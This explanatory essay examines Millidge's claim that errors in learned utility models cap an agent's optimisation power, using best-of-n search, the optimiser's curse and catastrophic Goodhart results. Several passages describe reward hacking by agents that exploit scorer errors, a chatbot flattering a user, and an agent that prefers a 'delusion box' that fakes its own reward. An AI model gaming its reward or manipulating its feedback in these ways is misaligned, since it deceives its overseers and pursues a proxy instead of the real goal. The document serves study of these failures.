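# How errors in a learned utility function limit an agent's optimisation power

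## The claim and the terms it uses

An agent that plans ahead has to tell better futures from worse ones. In the theory of rational choice, it does this with a utility function, which gives higher numbers to outcomes the agent ranks higher, and it picks the option with the highest number. The theory usually takes this function as given. Beren Millidge, in an essay written as part of his work at the AI safety company Conjecture, argued that engineers will not be able to give a highly capable AI system a complete utility function, so the system will have to learn one from examples. In his view, the learned function will contain errors, and strong search will find them. He concluded that the system's usable optimisation power is limited by how accurate the learned function is and how well it generalises to new situations.

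Millidge expects a slightly wrong goal to cause something like a malfunction in a machine, whereas an old worry in AI safety is that the machine would pursue that goal with complete competence. Whether he is right depends partly on evidence and partly on what "power" means. The word can mean at least three things here, and he does not specify which.

### How a planning agent chooses

Millidge critiques a design that AI safety writers call a wrapper mind, a search procedure wrapped around a fixed utility function. He sketches it in a few lines of code. The agent observes its surroundings and updates its estimate of the state of the world. It generates every available plan and uses a model of the world to predict the outcome of each. It scores each predicted outcome with the utility function, then executes the plan with the highest score. Choosing the highest-scoring option among all those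 considered is called argmax, and the part of the agent that generates options and picks among them is called the planner.

No physical system can generate every plan, so practical planners score a sample. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated robot arm with tasks such as putting an apple on a plate while obeying safety constraints. At each decision, the controller draws up to 75 candidate movements from a fixed policy, based on the current scene. A simulator predicts what each would do over the next five control steps, and a scoring rule gives equal weight to safety and progress on the task. The arm carries out the highest-scoring candidate for five steps, then the cycle repeats.

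Best-of-n draws n candidates from a base policy (the distribution of behaviour before any optimisation) and keeps the one that scores highest. It is a good running example because a single number, n, sets the strength of the search, and the base policy stays fixed as n changes.

The intended utility, V, is the utility function the designers want the agent to pursue. The problem starts with the scorer, a learned utility model, U, which is fitted to examples and estimates V. The planner has access only to U. Millidge contrasts U with a utility oracle, an imagined built-in function that scores every possible outcome correctly and consistently. He objects that the wrapper-mind picture implicitly assumes such an oracle.

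Fidelity is how closely U agrees with V on a stated distribution of cases. Generalisation is how well that agreement holds on cases unlike the training data. A model can have high fidelity on ordinary cases and still be useless on unusual ones. Some errors don't harm a planner. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that if U exceeds V by the same constant everywhere, the two functions rank every option identically, so more search does no damage. Errors matter when they change the order of the options, especially near the top.

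### Utility, reward and value

Machine learning uses related terms that do not correspond exactly to utility. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, reward is a signal that the training process uses to adjust behaviour. Value is a forecast of future reward from a given situation. If a chess program is rewarded only for winning, a strong position in the middle of the game brings no reward but has high value because a win is likely to follow. A reward model is a learned predictor of reward, and is the most common kind of learned utility model. For chatbots, developers usually fit it to human judgements about which of two answers is better.

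One commenter on Millidge's essay complained that he uses several of these notions interchangeably. The commenter distinguished four: an observer describing a learning agent's choices with a changing utility function, an agent updating its value estimates, an agent learning to predict its reward signal, and engineers using a learned reward model to train an agent. The argument depends on a learned function inside the planner, which only some of these involve. The commenter also thought it unlikely that an AI would consult any explicit, all-purpose utility calculator, learned or fixed, when planning.

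Millidge partly acknowledges this in a note. He treats reward and utility functions as the same thing in practice, since a designer can write a reward function to represent any finite utility function, and he uses "value" to mean long-term expected reward. Treating reward and utility as the same does little harm for his purposes, but confusing reward with value can do much more, as a later example shows.

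### Power in bits

Millidge gives no measure of optimisation power. The standard proposal comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Take the outcome the agent achieved, count the outcomes that rank at least as high in its preferences, and divide by the number of possible outcomes. Then take the logarithm:

optimisation power = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

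An agent that gets the second best of eight outcomes has exerted 2 bits of optimisation, because two of the eight outcomes are at least that good. A one-in-a-million outcome is about 20 bits. Counting fails when there are infinitely many outcomes, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with a default probability, the chance of doing at least this well if the agent had not acted. Two bits then means a default probability of one in four.

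For best-of-n, the default is the base policy. If we draw 1,000 candidates and keep the one with the highest U, it will typically be in about the top thousandth of the base policy's output, which is roughly 10 bits of optimisation. Each doubling of n adds about one more bit, so 20 bits takes about a million candidates.

Those 10 bits are measured by U's ranking. If U ranked the candidates exactly as V does, the search would also achieve 10 bits by V's ranking, which is the one the designers care about. If U were unrelated to V, the winner would be no better by V's ranking than a random draw. Typically, half of the base policy's output would be at least as good, which gives about one bit, the same as with no search. If the candidates U ranks highest are among the worst by V's ranking, the search leaves the designers worse off than a random draw would.

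A known defect of the measure is that it uses only the order of outcomes and ignores how much better one is than another. The second-best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to account for these differences, but this is difficult because a utility function has no natural zero or unit. Measuring utility from the worst outcome avoids that problem, but then adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening can make the score arbitrarily low.

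Bits also don't measure effort. A reader of Yudkowsky's post distinguished power, which an outsider can see in the results, from effort, which is the amount of internal search. In best-of-n, effort is the number of candidates scored. In these terms, Millidge's thesis is that beyond some point more effort stops increasing power.

### How far the search has moved

KL divergence measures how far an optimised policy has moved from the base policy. Each behaviour has a probability under the optimised policy and a probability under the base policy. KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, averaged over behaviours in proportion to how often the optimised policy produces them. It is zero when the two policies are identical.

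*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami and colleagues, 2024) proves that the divergence for best-of-n never exceeds log n − (n − 1)/n. With 1,000 candidates, the limit is about 5.9 in natural logarithms, or 8.5 bits. This differs from the 10 bits above because it measures the shift in the whole distribution of behaviour, while the 10 bits measure how high the chosen candidate ranks.

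Researchers often plot quality against KL divergence. Nathan Lambert, in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the typical curve, in which a learned score keeps climbing while real quality peaks and then declines. Overoptimisation is the stretch after the peak, where further optimisation raises U and lowers V. Lambert separates it from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised model gets better at what U measures, even on new cases, but U measures the wrong thing. One of his examples of a proxy failing is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, where the chatbot congratulated a user who said they felt like a god and a prophet.

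KL divergence does not measure damage. Wahi notes that a policy can move a long way in directions where the scorer stays accurate. A policy can also do badly after a tiny move if a serious scoring error lies close to its starting point.

### The argument in four steps

With the terms in place, Millidge's reasoning goes as follows.

1. Capable agents must learn their utility function. For complex goals in a complex world, nobody can write down a function that scores every possible state correctly. Millidge supports this with a thought experiment about a machine that maximises paperclips, and says openly that he cannot prove it.
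2. Search pushes the learned function to where it is wrong. A planner hunting for high scores works as an adversary of its own scorer, since a strange plan that fools the scorer is often easier to find than a plan that solves the problem.
3. Acting on those errors is incoherent action. The chosen plans fit noise in the utility model, and they do not add up to the pursuit of a coherent alien goal.
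4. So the optimisation power the agent can use is bounded by the fidelity and generalisation of its utility model.

The second step is the easiest to see in practice. In one of Khattar and colleagues' tasks, a robot arm had to place a frying pan. Going from 5 candidate movements to 75 raised the average predicted reward of the chosen movements from 0.119 to 0.196, while their reward in an error-free simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The researchers had deliberately put errors in the simulator that scored the candidates, so the result shows the effect of searching with a faulty scorer but doesn't measure how faulty learned scorers are. They also picked this task because the effect was strong there. Over all 60 task cases, going from one candidate to 75 with faulty scorers still raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, though a perfect scorer would have brought it to 49.8%.

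Another commenter immediately objected to the third step, arguing that an agent maximising any utility function, however bizarre, chooses coherently. If the objection holds, a planner that exploits U's errors is very good at maximising U, and the fourth step needs some other support.

Millidge sees some reason for hope in the argument. He says the usual catastrophe story assumes that the goals people try to instil will fail to carry over to new situations, while the agent's real, unwanted goal will carry over perfectly. The second assumption reintroduces the oracle. If the agent learns its utility function with the same kind of neural network it uses for everything else, he expects the function to generalise about as far as its other abilities do. An agent pushed well past that range would be unable to pursue any goal reliably, good or bad. Developers could also correct a learned function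 after deployment by supplying better data. In a footnote, he adds that a sensible developer would not let the agent take the argmax, and would instead have it track its own uncertainty or use a quantiliser, which picks at random from the better options.

He acknowledges that the utility model may learn the wrong lesson from its examples, that the planner may find inputs the model misjudges, and that the model's content may drift as the agent keeps learning. He also grants that a machine with a mangled utility function could still take over the world, depending on how much the mangling harms its abilities. That concession is hard to reconcile with a general limit on power, unless "power" has two meanings here.

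### Three yardsticks for power

An agent's optimisation power can mean at least three things: how well it performs according to its own learned utility U, how well it performs according to the intended utility V, or how much it changes the world, regardless of who likes the result.

Errors in U do not limit optimisation power on the first measure, the score under U. Adding candidates to a best-of-n search cannot lower the highest U score, because the old candidates remain in the pool. Any bound of the kind Millidge has in mind must therefore concern V or the world.

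*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a small example that shows how much U and V can differ. An agent moves between three states. The reward per step is 0 in the common state, −1 in the middle state and, say, 100 in the goal state. The agent can get from the common state to the goal only through the middle state, and after reaching the goal it returns to the common state. Suppose that each attempt to leave the common state succeeds one time in a hundred. A full circuit then takes about 102 steps on average and earns a total reward of 99, or 0.97 per step, which is the best any policy can do.

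Suppose the learned reward has one error, which is that it assigns the middle state 5, a twentieth of the goal's reward. Going round the circuit then averages 1.03 per step, while staying in the middle state for ever earns 5 per step, so an agent that maximises U stays there. No policy ranks higher under U, but under V this policy loses 1 on every step, the worst average any policy can get. Every alternative is therefore at least as good under V, and Yudkowsky's formula gives the agent's policy zero bits.

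The error is confusing reward with value. People like being in the middle state because of where it leads, and the learned reward function rewards the agent for being there. Marklund and colleagues prove that a common method of learning rewards from human choices makes this mistake, even with unlimited data, when people consider the future while comparing single steps. This supports the commenter who wanted Millidge to distinguish between his terms.

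Neither score measures how much the agent alters its surroundings. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is to stop a certain coin from landing heads on its next flip. Slightly more than half of all outcomes meet that goal, so meeting it scores slightly less than one bit. The AI would still score less than one bit if it vaporised the coin and then built a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the energy of a whole star, to power its efforts to make sure the coin was gone.

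## Why a capable agent may have to learn its utility function

Millidge supports his first premise by trying to write a utility function for a paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If programmers can't turn even this one-sentence goal into a working function, they are unlikely to succeed with the goals people care about.

The output is a single number, the count of paperclips in the far future. Even this simple output can cause a problem, because the count has no upper limit. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, Peter de Blanc (2009) showed that if an agent considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and its utility function has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, so the agent cannot compare its options. The proof needs some assumptions, one of which he admits may be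 implausible. Designers could avoid the problem by simply capping the count.

The input is much harder because a program can't take the universe as its argument. It has to take either the agent's observations or the contents of the agent's internal model, and Millidge finds problems with both.

Suppose the utility function counts the paperclips the agent can see. The agent then does best by staring at the pile it already has, because it loses utility whenever it looks away to make more. The designers would also need to know what a universe full of paperclips looks like through the agent's sensors. If the agent later adds a new kind of camera or takes an old one offline for repairs, a function written for the original data will produce meaningless numbers.

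People care about things they can't currently observe. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives the example of his dogs, which he can neither see nor hear as he writes. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they are, whatever his senses show him. He proposes that an agent first infer a model of its environment and then compute utility from that model.

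### When the agent's model changes

A utility function defined on the agent's internal model can count paperclips the agent isn't observing. But a learning agent revises its model, sometimes drastically, and a fixed function may then refer to things the new model doesn't contain. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an agent's ontology is the set of states and objects in its model of the world. His example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, so its utility function depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms, and the old function would have no input.

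De Blanc also tried to resolve such a crisis without any new data about utility. In his test case, an agent wants to be at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, then discovers that there are five. His method looks for a translation between the old and new models that lets each predict the other's movements and sensor readings as closely as possible. The best translation from ten runs matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle position almost evenly between the two old inner ones. The translated utility function gave 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to every other position, as common sense suggests.

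De Blanc's method is a small counterexample to the claim that an agent must learn its utility function, since a hand-written function still worked after the model changed. But it is far from a general solution. De Blanc calls it ad hoc, and it covers only models with a finite list of states and requires too much computation for large ones. The programmer also knew both models in advance. Millidge thinks this requirement is the bigger obstacle, because designers writing the function at the start would have to understand the internal representations of a future system far more capable than they are.

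Hibbard gets round this by writing specifications that the agent later matches to structures in its learned model. A specification of a person might include a name, a physical description and some photographs. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. But matching photographs to a structure in the model is a recognition task, and engineers normally solve such tasks by training on examples. Millidge similarly argues in a footnote that if designers write the utility function in human concepts and the agent learns from examples how those concepts correspond to its internal states, the result is still a learned utility model, with one more part.

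*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no mathematically defined utility function can capture values, because an organism's value system consists of many mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different contexts. This makes a hand-written function less likely to succeed, but it doesn't rule out a utility function, since the function can take context as an input. Conflicts in people's values that can't be settled would be a more serious problem, because V itself would not be well defined and a learned U would have no consistent target.

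### Learning the goal

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that starts with many candidate utility functions and a probability for each. *Value learners and wireheading* explains how it chooses. In symbols, the agent picks the action with the highest value of

Σₕ P(h | action) × Σᵤ P(u | h) × u(h)

where h is a possible history of the agent's actions and observations, and u is a candidate utility function. P(u | h) is the probability the agent would give to u after living through h. The agent therefore judges each future by what it would have learned about its goal by then.

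A drone might have to choose whether to deliver a sandwich to its owner's office or home. If it gives a 60% probability to the owner wanting the sandwich at the office, and a correct delivery has a utility of 1, flying straight to the office has an expected utility of 0.6. If asking the owner would settle the question and the delay reduces utility by 0.1, asking first has an expected utility of 0.9, so the drone asks.

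The designers still have to supply the rule for P(u | h), which determines what counts as evidence about the goal. A bad rule could make the agent confident in the wrong goal. The agent may also have a reason to interfere with its own learning. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when some types of value-learning agent face this problem and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

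Dewey's agent uses a fixed rule to update its beliefs about what is valuable, which complicates Millidge's contrast between learned utility functions and wrapper minds. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the blogger nostalgebraist emphasises that nothing inside a wrapper mind can change its goal, and points out that humans became far more capable than other apes without being wrapper minds.

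A reader of *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (nostalgebraist, 2022) asked whether a paperclip maximiser would still be a wrapper mind if it learned from people what a paperclip is. Its instruction would be fixed, but it would have to learn what the instruction means. It might conclude that paperclips are for holding paper together, and so keep both people and paper in existence.

A utility function can also be both learned and fixed in a simpler way, if developers train a utility model, freeze it and build a planner around it. One commenter on Millidge's essay suggested that this kind of wrapper remains possible, though perhaps less efficient. If so, the first premise rules out only a wrapper around a perfect function. That doesn't undermine the rest of Millidge's argument, which needs only a planner that relies on an imperfect estimate. It does more to weaken his hope that developers could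 correct the function after deployment, since a frozen function doesn't respond to new data. Hibbard also argues that, under some usual assumptions, an agent able to modify its own utility function would choose not to.

### Goals a program can check

In chess and Go, programmers can write the goal down exactly. The rules fix every possible position and define a win, so nothing the agent discovers will change what its goal refers to. Hibbard distinguishes environments that designers know completely, such as chess, from those they know something about but that are too complex to program in advance, such as the physical world. An agent can have an exact goal without knowing the rules. According to Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a single agent learned to play noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the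 rules. Even with an exact goal, strong programs often use learned evaluators to judge unfinished games.

Developers now train language models in a similar way. The model writes a solution, and a program tests the code, compares the final answer with a known one, or checks a formal proof. The model receives a reward if the solution passes. This kind of reinforcement learning became a standard part of training for mathematics and programming in 2025 and 2026, and by late 2026 AI systems were producing research-level proofs that computers could check line by line. However, Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe next-token prediction, in which a model learns to continue text, as the main training method for frontier systems, with reinforcement learning still important.

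How close a checker comes to a utility oracle depends on the task. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Unless the checker has a bug, no invalid proof will pass, even if an agent searches through a billion candidates. The checker is therefore about as good as an oracle when the goal is to prove a given formal statement. But the formal statement may differ from the theorem mathematicians had in mind, and the checker cannot test whether the theorem was worth proving.

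Passing software tests is an imperfect proxy for correctness, even though no part of the scorer is learned. For example, if a suite checks a sorting program with twenty tests, a program that only stores the twenty expected answers will pass.

A program can check a finished proof or piece of code before anyone acts on it, but no program can check in advance what a plan to run a hospital would do to the patients. So whether an agent has to learn its utility function depends more on its goals than on its capability. A system can become very capable by training on goals that a program can check, but if it has to plan for open-ended goals in the outside world, it will probably need a learned estimate of how good the results would be.

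### AIXI and its reward channel

Millidge's standard example of a wrapper mind is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter that no computer could run exactly. AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and gives more weight to simpler ones. An environment that takes a program of L bits to describe gets a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so ten extra bits reduce the weight about a thousandfold. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

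One commenter objected that AIXI is a poor example because it has no utility function. AIXI receives reward through an input channel, along with its other observations, and learns to predict both. The disagreement is partly about the word "utility", because Hutter's original paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, defines utility as the sum of future credits. But the commenter is right that AIXI needs no built-in function for scoring states of the world.

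That doesn't remove the problem Millidge raised, because someone outside the agent still has to decide what earns a reward. AIXI also has to learn which actions lead to reward, so it plans using learned estimates. The same commenter believed that AIXI explores too little and can stay permanently wrong about actions it hasn't tried. On this reading, AIXI fits the first premise.

De Blanc considers relying on a reward channel unsatisfactory because reward is only a proxy for the changes designers want in the world, and the agent may manipulate the system that supplies it. Hibbard recounts an argument by Ring and Orseau about a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its own observations. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected reward from using the box is at least p, because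 a working box gives the maximum reward, while the expected reward from not using it is at most rp + (1 − p). The agent will therefore prefer the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.9, the threshold is about 91%, and exploration can raise p further.

Wyeth and Hutter replace AIXI's reward with a utility function over whole histories of actions and observations. They prove that a best policy exists if the function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make little difference to it. Without continuity, even a clear goal can lack a best plan. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t earns 1 − 1/t. The agent should press the button eventually, but waiting one more step is always better. The theorem shows that such agents make mathematical sense, but it does not show how to write the function for a goal in the physical world. *Save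 the princess* adds that in a world at least as complex as the agent, a utility-based AIXI would apply its function only to approximations of the world, never to its true state.

### Agents that may have no utility function

Many trained agents act without comparing plans. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge distinguishes planning at decision time (direct optimisation) from acting on a trained policy (amortised optimisation). A planner works out each decision afresh, for instance by searching a tree of possible moves, whereas a trained policy goes straight from the situation to an action. The difficult computation happens during training, when reward is used only to adjust the policy.

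A planner depends much more heavily on its utility model than a policy that learns by trial and error. The policy gets its rewards in training for things it actually did, and once deployed it can act without any scorer. A planner that compares 1,000 plans needs scores for 1,000 imagined futures. At least 999 of those futures will never happen, so experience can't directly correct their scores.

The two designs mix in practice. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, used trained networks to guide its search. Chatbot developers often train a policy against a learned reward model, whose errors can shape the policy even if the finished chatbot never uses the reward model. A trained network might also learn to plan internally. Millidge thought this would be difficult within a single pass through the networks of the time, but he regarded step-by-step written reasoning as a basic form of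 planning. Language models now often reason at length before they answer, which makes the two designs harder to tell apart.

A reply to nostalgebraist's question in *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* suggests that real learning systems have something closer to a spread of possible goals, which depends on the situation and changes with experience. Defenders of the utility picture answer that an AI doesn't need to contain an explicit utility function. They argue that as it gets better at resolving conflicts among its aims, some utility function will describe its behaviour increasingly well. Money-pump arguments, in which a trader repeatedly takes money from an agent with circular preferences, are one reason to expect this.

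However, Millidge's second step applies only where a learned utility function guides decisions, either while the agent plans or while developers train it. A utility function that merely describes behaviour gives a search no scores to exploit, because nothing in the agent uses it. An agent without a learned utility function to guide it can still act badly in an unfamiliar situation, but the cause will be how its policy generalises.

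## Why search favours the errors of a learned utility function

A planner that takes the option with the highest learned score tends to take one whose score is too high. This happens even if the utility model is right on average and nobody is trying to fool it. To see why, write the learned utility of an option as

U = V + X

where V is its intended utility and X is the model's error. An option can reach a high U through a high V, a high X or a bit of both, so a search for high U is also a search for high X. What it finds depends on the pattern of the errors. Some patterns waste part of the search, others waste all of it, and a few leave the designers worse off than no search at all.

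### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this effect in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several options and an executive picks the highest estimate. They assumed unbiased estimates, meaning that the error on each option averages zero. The chosen option will still, on average, turn out worse than its estimate. The argument fits on one line:

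average of the highest U ≥ highest V ≥ average V of the chosen option

The first inequality holds because the truly best option's U equals the highest V on average, and the highest U is never below that option's U. The second holds because no choice can beat the best option. Since the planner chooses the option with the highest U, the gap between the two ends of the line is the average error of its choice, also called the expected disappointment.

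If three options are all worth zero and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, all of which is error. With 30 such options, the average is about 2, according to a textbook passage that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes.

The curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the executive picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports these numbers and corrects a simulation error that had put the disappointment at one standard deviation at only 0.22.

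Their remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior, a view of how good such options usually are. This lowers high estimates, and lowers the noisiest ones most. A reader of *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labelled 50. The labels on the other nine have large random errors, and the highest is 60, but all nine boxes contain 45 coins. Someone who allows for the noise takes the box with 50 and gets five more coins than someone who trusts the highest label.

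Other readers asked where the prior should come from. One answer is to estimate it from the options themselves, using a hierarchical model. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes a similar hierarchical analysis that its author's team published a year after Smith and Winkler.

The correction does not always improve a planner's choice. If every option has the same prior and normal errors of the same size, the correction shrinks all the estimates by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. The planner then makes the same choice as before, but with an accurate forecast of how good that choice will be.

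### A scorer that is half noise

Suppose that V and X vary independently across the base policy's candidates, and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Half the variance in the scores is then noise. Suppose also that best-of-n draws 1,000 of these candidates and keeps the one with the highest U.

The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24. U is the sum of two such variables, the true value V and the error X, so its standard deviation is √2, and the winner's U averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.58. V and X contribute equally to U, so on average each accounts for half of the winner's score. The winner's true value therefore averages about 2.3, compared with 3.2 if the candidate were chosen by V itself.

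For normal distributions there is a general rule:

average gain in V = r × the gain with a perfect scorer

where r is the correlation between U and V across the base policy's candidates. Here r is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and 0.71 × 3.24 gives roughly 2.3 again.

A candidate worth 2.29 is in the top 1.1% of the base policy's output by V's ranking, which is about 6.5 bits. The search used 10 bits by U's ranking to find it. With a million candidates, the search uses 20 bits and finds a candidate worth 3.44, or 11.7 usable bits. As n grows, the usable share falls slowly towards r², which is one half in this example. The share depends on r² because the tail of the normal curve thins out roughly like e^(−z²/2). The bits needed to reach z standard deviations above the mean therefore grow roughly with z², so multiplying z by r multiplies the bits by r². If the errors had a standard deviation of 2 instead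 of 1, r² would be one fifth, and each usable bit would eventually require five bits of search.

This kind of error lowers V for a given n but doesn't cap it. V keeps rising as n grows, so a worse scorer just needs more candidates. To match a perfect scorer's best of 1,000, the half-noise scorer needs about 250,000. Evaluating that many can be a serious burden, but if all errors in learned utility models were like this, Millidge's conclusion would be wrong, because an agent could reach any level of optimisation power, by the designers' ranking, by searching enough candidates.

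### A scorer that is almost always right

Another scorer might give exactly V for an average of 999 in every 1,000 candidates. It would score the rest 10 too high, whatever their true value.

This scorer is far better by ordinary tests. Its correlation with V is 0.95, and it ranks two random candidates correctly 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% for the half-noise scorer. But in a search through 1,000 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the false bonus. A candidate with the bonus will score about 10, far above the 3.24 that the best accurately scored candidate typically reaches, so the search selects it. If only one candidate has the bonus, its true value is no better than that of a random draw.

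The table gives the average V of the winner for each scorer.

| Candidates | Perfect scorer | Half-noise scorer | Rare-error scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 1.50 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 3.10 | 2.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 | 3.24 |

With the rare-error scorer, V peaks at about 2.3 near 140 candidates, drops to about 0.9 near 2,600, and returns to its peak only around 55,000. It recovers because dozens of candidates then have the bonus, and since the bonuses are all equal, the search ranks those candidates by their true value. A search through a million candidates is in effect a perfect search through the thousand or so with a bonus. The flaw wastes about 10 bits in total, and every bit after that is usable. Somewhere between one million and ten million candidates, the rare-error scorer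 overtakes the half-noise scorer again.

A small test set will probably miss this flaw. A sample of 100 random candidates contains no false bonus nine times out of ten, and a sample of 1,000 contains none 37% of the time. Developers would need about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Testing draws candidates at random, whereas search selects the highest-scoring ones, where the false bonuses are. Fidelity on the base policy's ordinary output is therefore weak evidence of fidelity on the candidates that a strong search selects, so worst-case bounds on search depend on both the average error and how well the test data cover the options the search might choose.

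Someone who knew about the false bonuses could correct for them. Above a score of about 5.7, false bonuses are more common than genuine high values, so the planner could discount those scores and do almost as well as with a perfect scorer. The same Bayesian correction leaves the half-noise planner's choice unchanged, but here it would improve the choice. However, it requires knowing what the errors look like, and a developer whose test set shows none has no reason to suspect them.

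### Light and heavy tails

The recovery in the last column of the table depends on the false bonuses all being the same size. If their size varied with no upper limit, a longer search would keep finding bigger ones. So the effect of a longer search depends heavily on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare.

Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Normal errors are light-tailed, while gains and losses in financial markets are a standard example of heavy tails. When the sum of two independent variables of similar spread is very large, both are usually fairly large if they are normal, but if they are heavy-tailed, one is usually enormous and the other ordinary. If the enormous one is the error X, the search has selected an option that scores highly because of its error and has only ordinary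 true utility.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved theorems about this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. In one version, the planner keeps only candidates whose U is above some threshold, then raises the threshold indefinitely. Suppose that V and the error X are independent. If X is heavy-tailed and V's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average V of the surviving candidates falls back to the base policy's average, so the search achieves nothing. If instead X's tail is thinner than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the survivors' average V grows without limit. Both flawed scorers in the table have thin-tailed errors, which is why the values in their columns rise at the end.

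Kwa and colleagues call the wasted search "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. They also studied the usual defence in chatbot training. Developers penalise the policy for moving away from the base policy, as measured by KL divergence, in the hope of keeping it where the reward model is accurate. The penalty can fail completely when scores are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any target score and any limit on the divergence, however small, some policy beats the target within the limit.

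The construction makes very high scores slightly less rare. Suppose that under the base policy the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. A new policy could produce scores above 1,000 once in every hundred attempts instead of once in a billion. Its average score would rise by about 15, for a KL divergence of about 0.15 in natural logarithms. A second policy could produce scores above a million once in every 100,000 attempts, which would also raise the average by about 15, but with a divergence of only about 0.0003. The second policy behaves like the base policy almost all the time, so if V is light-tailed, its average V hardly changes. The construction fails when scores are light-tailed, because high scores are then so rare under the base policy that making them more common adds too much divergence.

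If the errors are light-tailed and independent of V, the penalty does much better. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each behaviour's base probability by e^(U/β), where β is the weight on the penalty, and then rescales the results to sum to one. Since U = V + X, this multiplier is the product of e^(V/β) and e^(X/β). With normal errors, for example, independence means that the e^(X/β) factor has no effect on the distribution of V. V therefore rises exactly as much as it would with no error at the same β, although the policy also diverges further from the base probabilities because it favours behaviours with high X.

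The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist within the limit, but not how likely training is to find them. Kwa and colleagues think that likelihood depends on the details of training, and note that a bounded reward function would rule the problem out. But bounding has a drawback when the goal itself is heavy-tailed, because a capped reward would give a trading system, for example, no incentive to take very large gains or losses into account.

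They then measured the tails of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the chunks of text that language models process), and Starling to score 16,000 passages from a Llama chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though Starling's on random tokens was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored very highly, using a method from attacks on chatbots. The highest-scoring sequence they found scored only 2.2 and was extraordinarily improbable. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would raise its average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13.

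This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but 16,000 samples reach only about 14 bits into the tail, and the search covered a tiny part of a space of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ sequences. The researchers also measured the tail of U, while the theorems about wasted search concern the tail of X, which nobody can measure without knowing V.

### Between a discount and a disaster

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out several cases between those extremes. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation of the measure becomes useless, from a strong one, where it becomes harmful.

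In their simplest case, V is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the errors follow an exponential distribution. As the planner becomes more selective, the average V of the selected candidates rises and then levels off. It levels off at 0.90 if the average error is 0.1, but at 0.58 if the average error is 1, compared with 0.50 for a random candidate. The plateau appears because the tail of an exponential distribution has the same shape wherever it starts. Once the selection threshold exceeds 1, the highest possible V, raising it further increases the error a candidate needs to pass but doesn't change the distribution of V among the candidates that pass. The size of the errors therefore sets a ceiling on usable power, as Millidge's argument requires.

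If the errors follow a power law, in which the chance of an extreme value falls only as fast as a power of its size, V first rises as the search becomes more selective, then drops sharply to the average for a random candidate. If V also follows a power law, the result depends on which tail is heavier. When V has the heavier tail, the correlation between U and V among the top candidates approaches 1, so U becomes a better guide to V as selection increases. When the errors have the heavier tail, the search can eventually lower V, but this may require very strong selection. In one example, V began to fall only when the planner was keeping about one candidate in four million.

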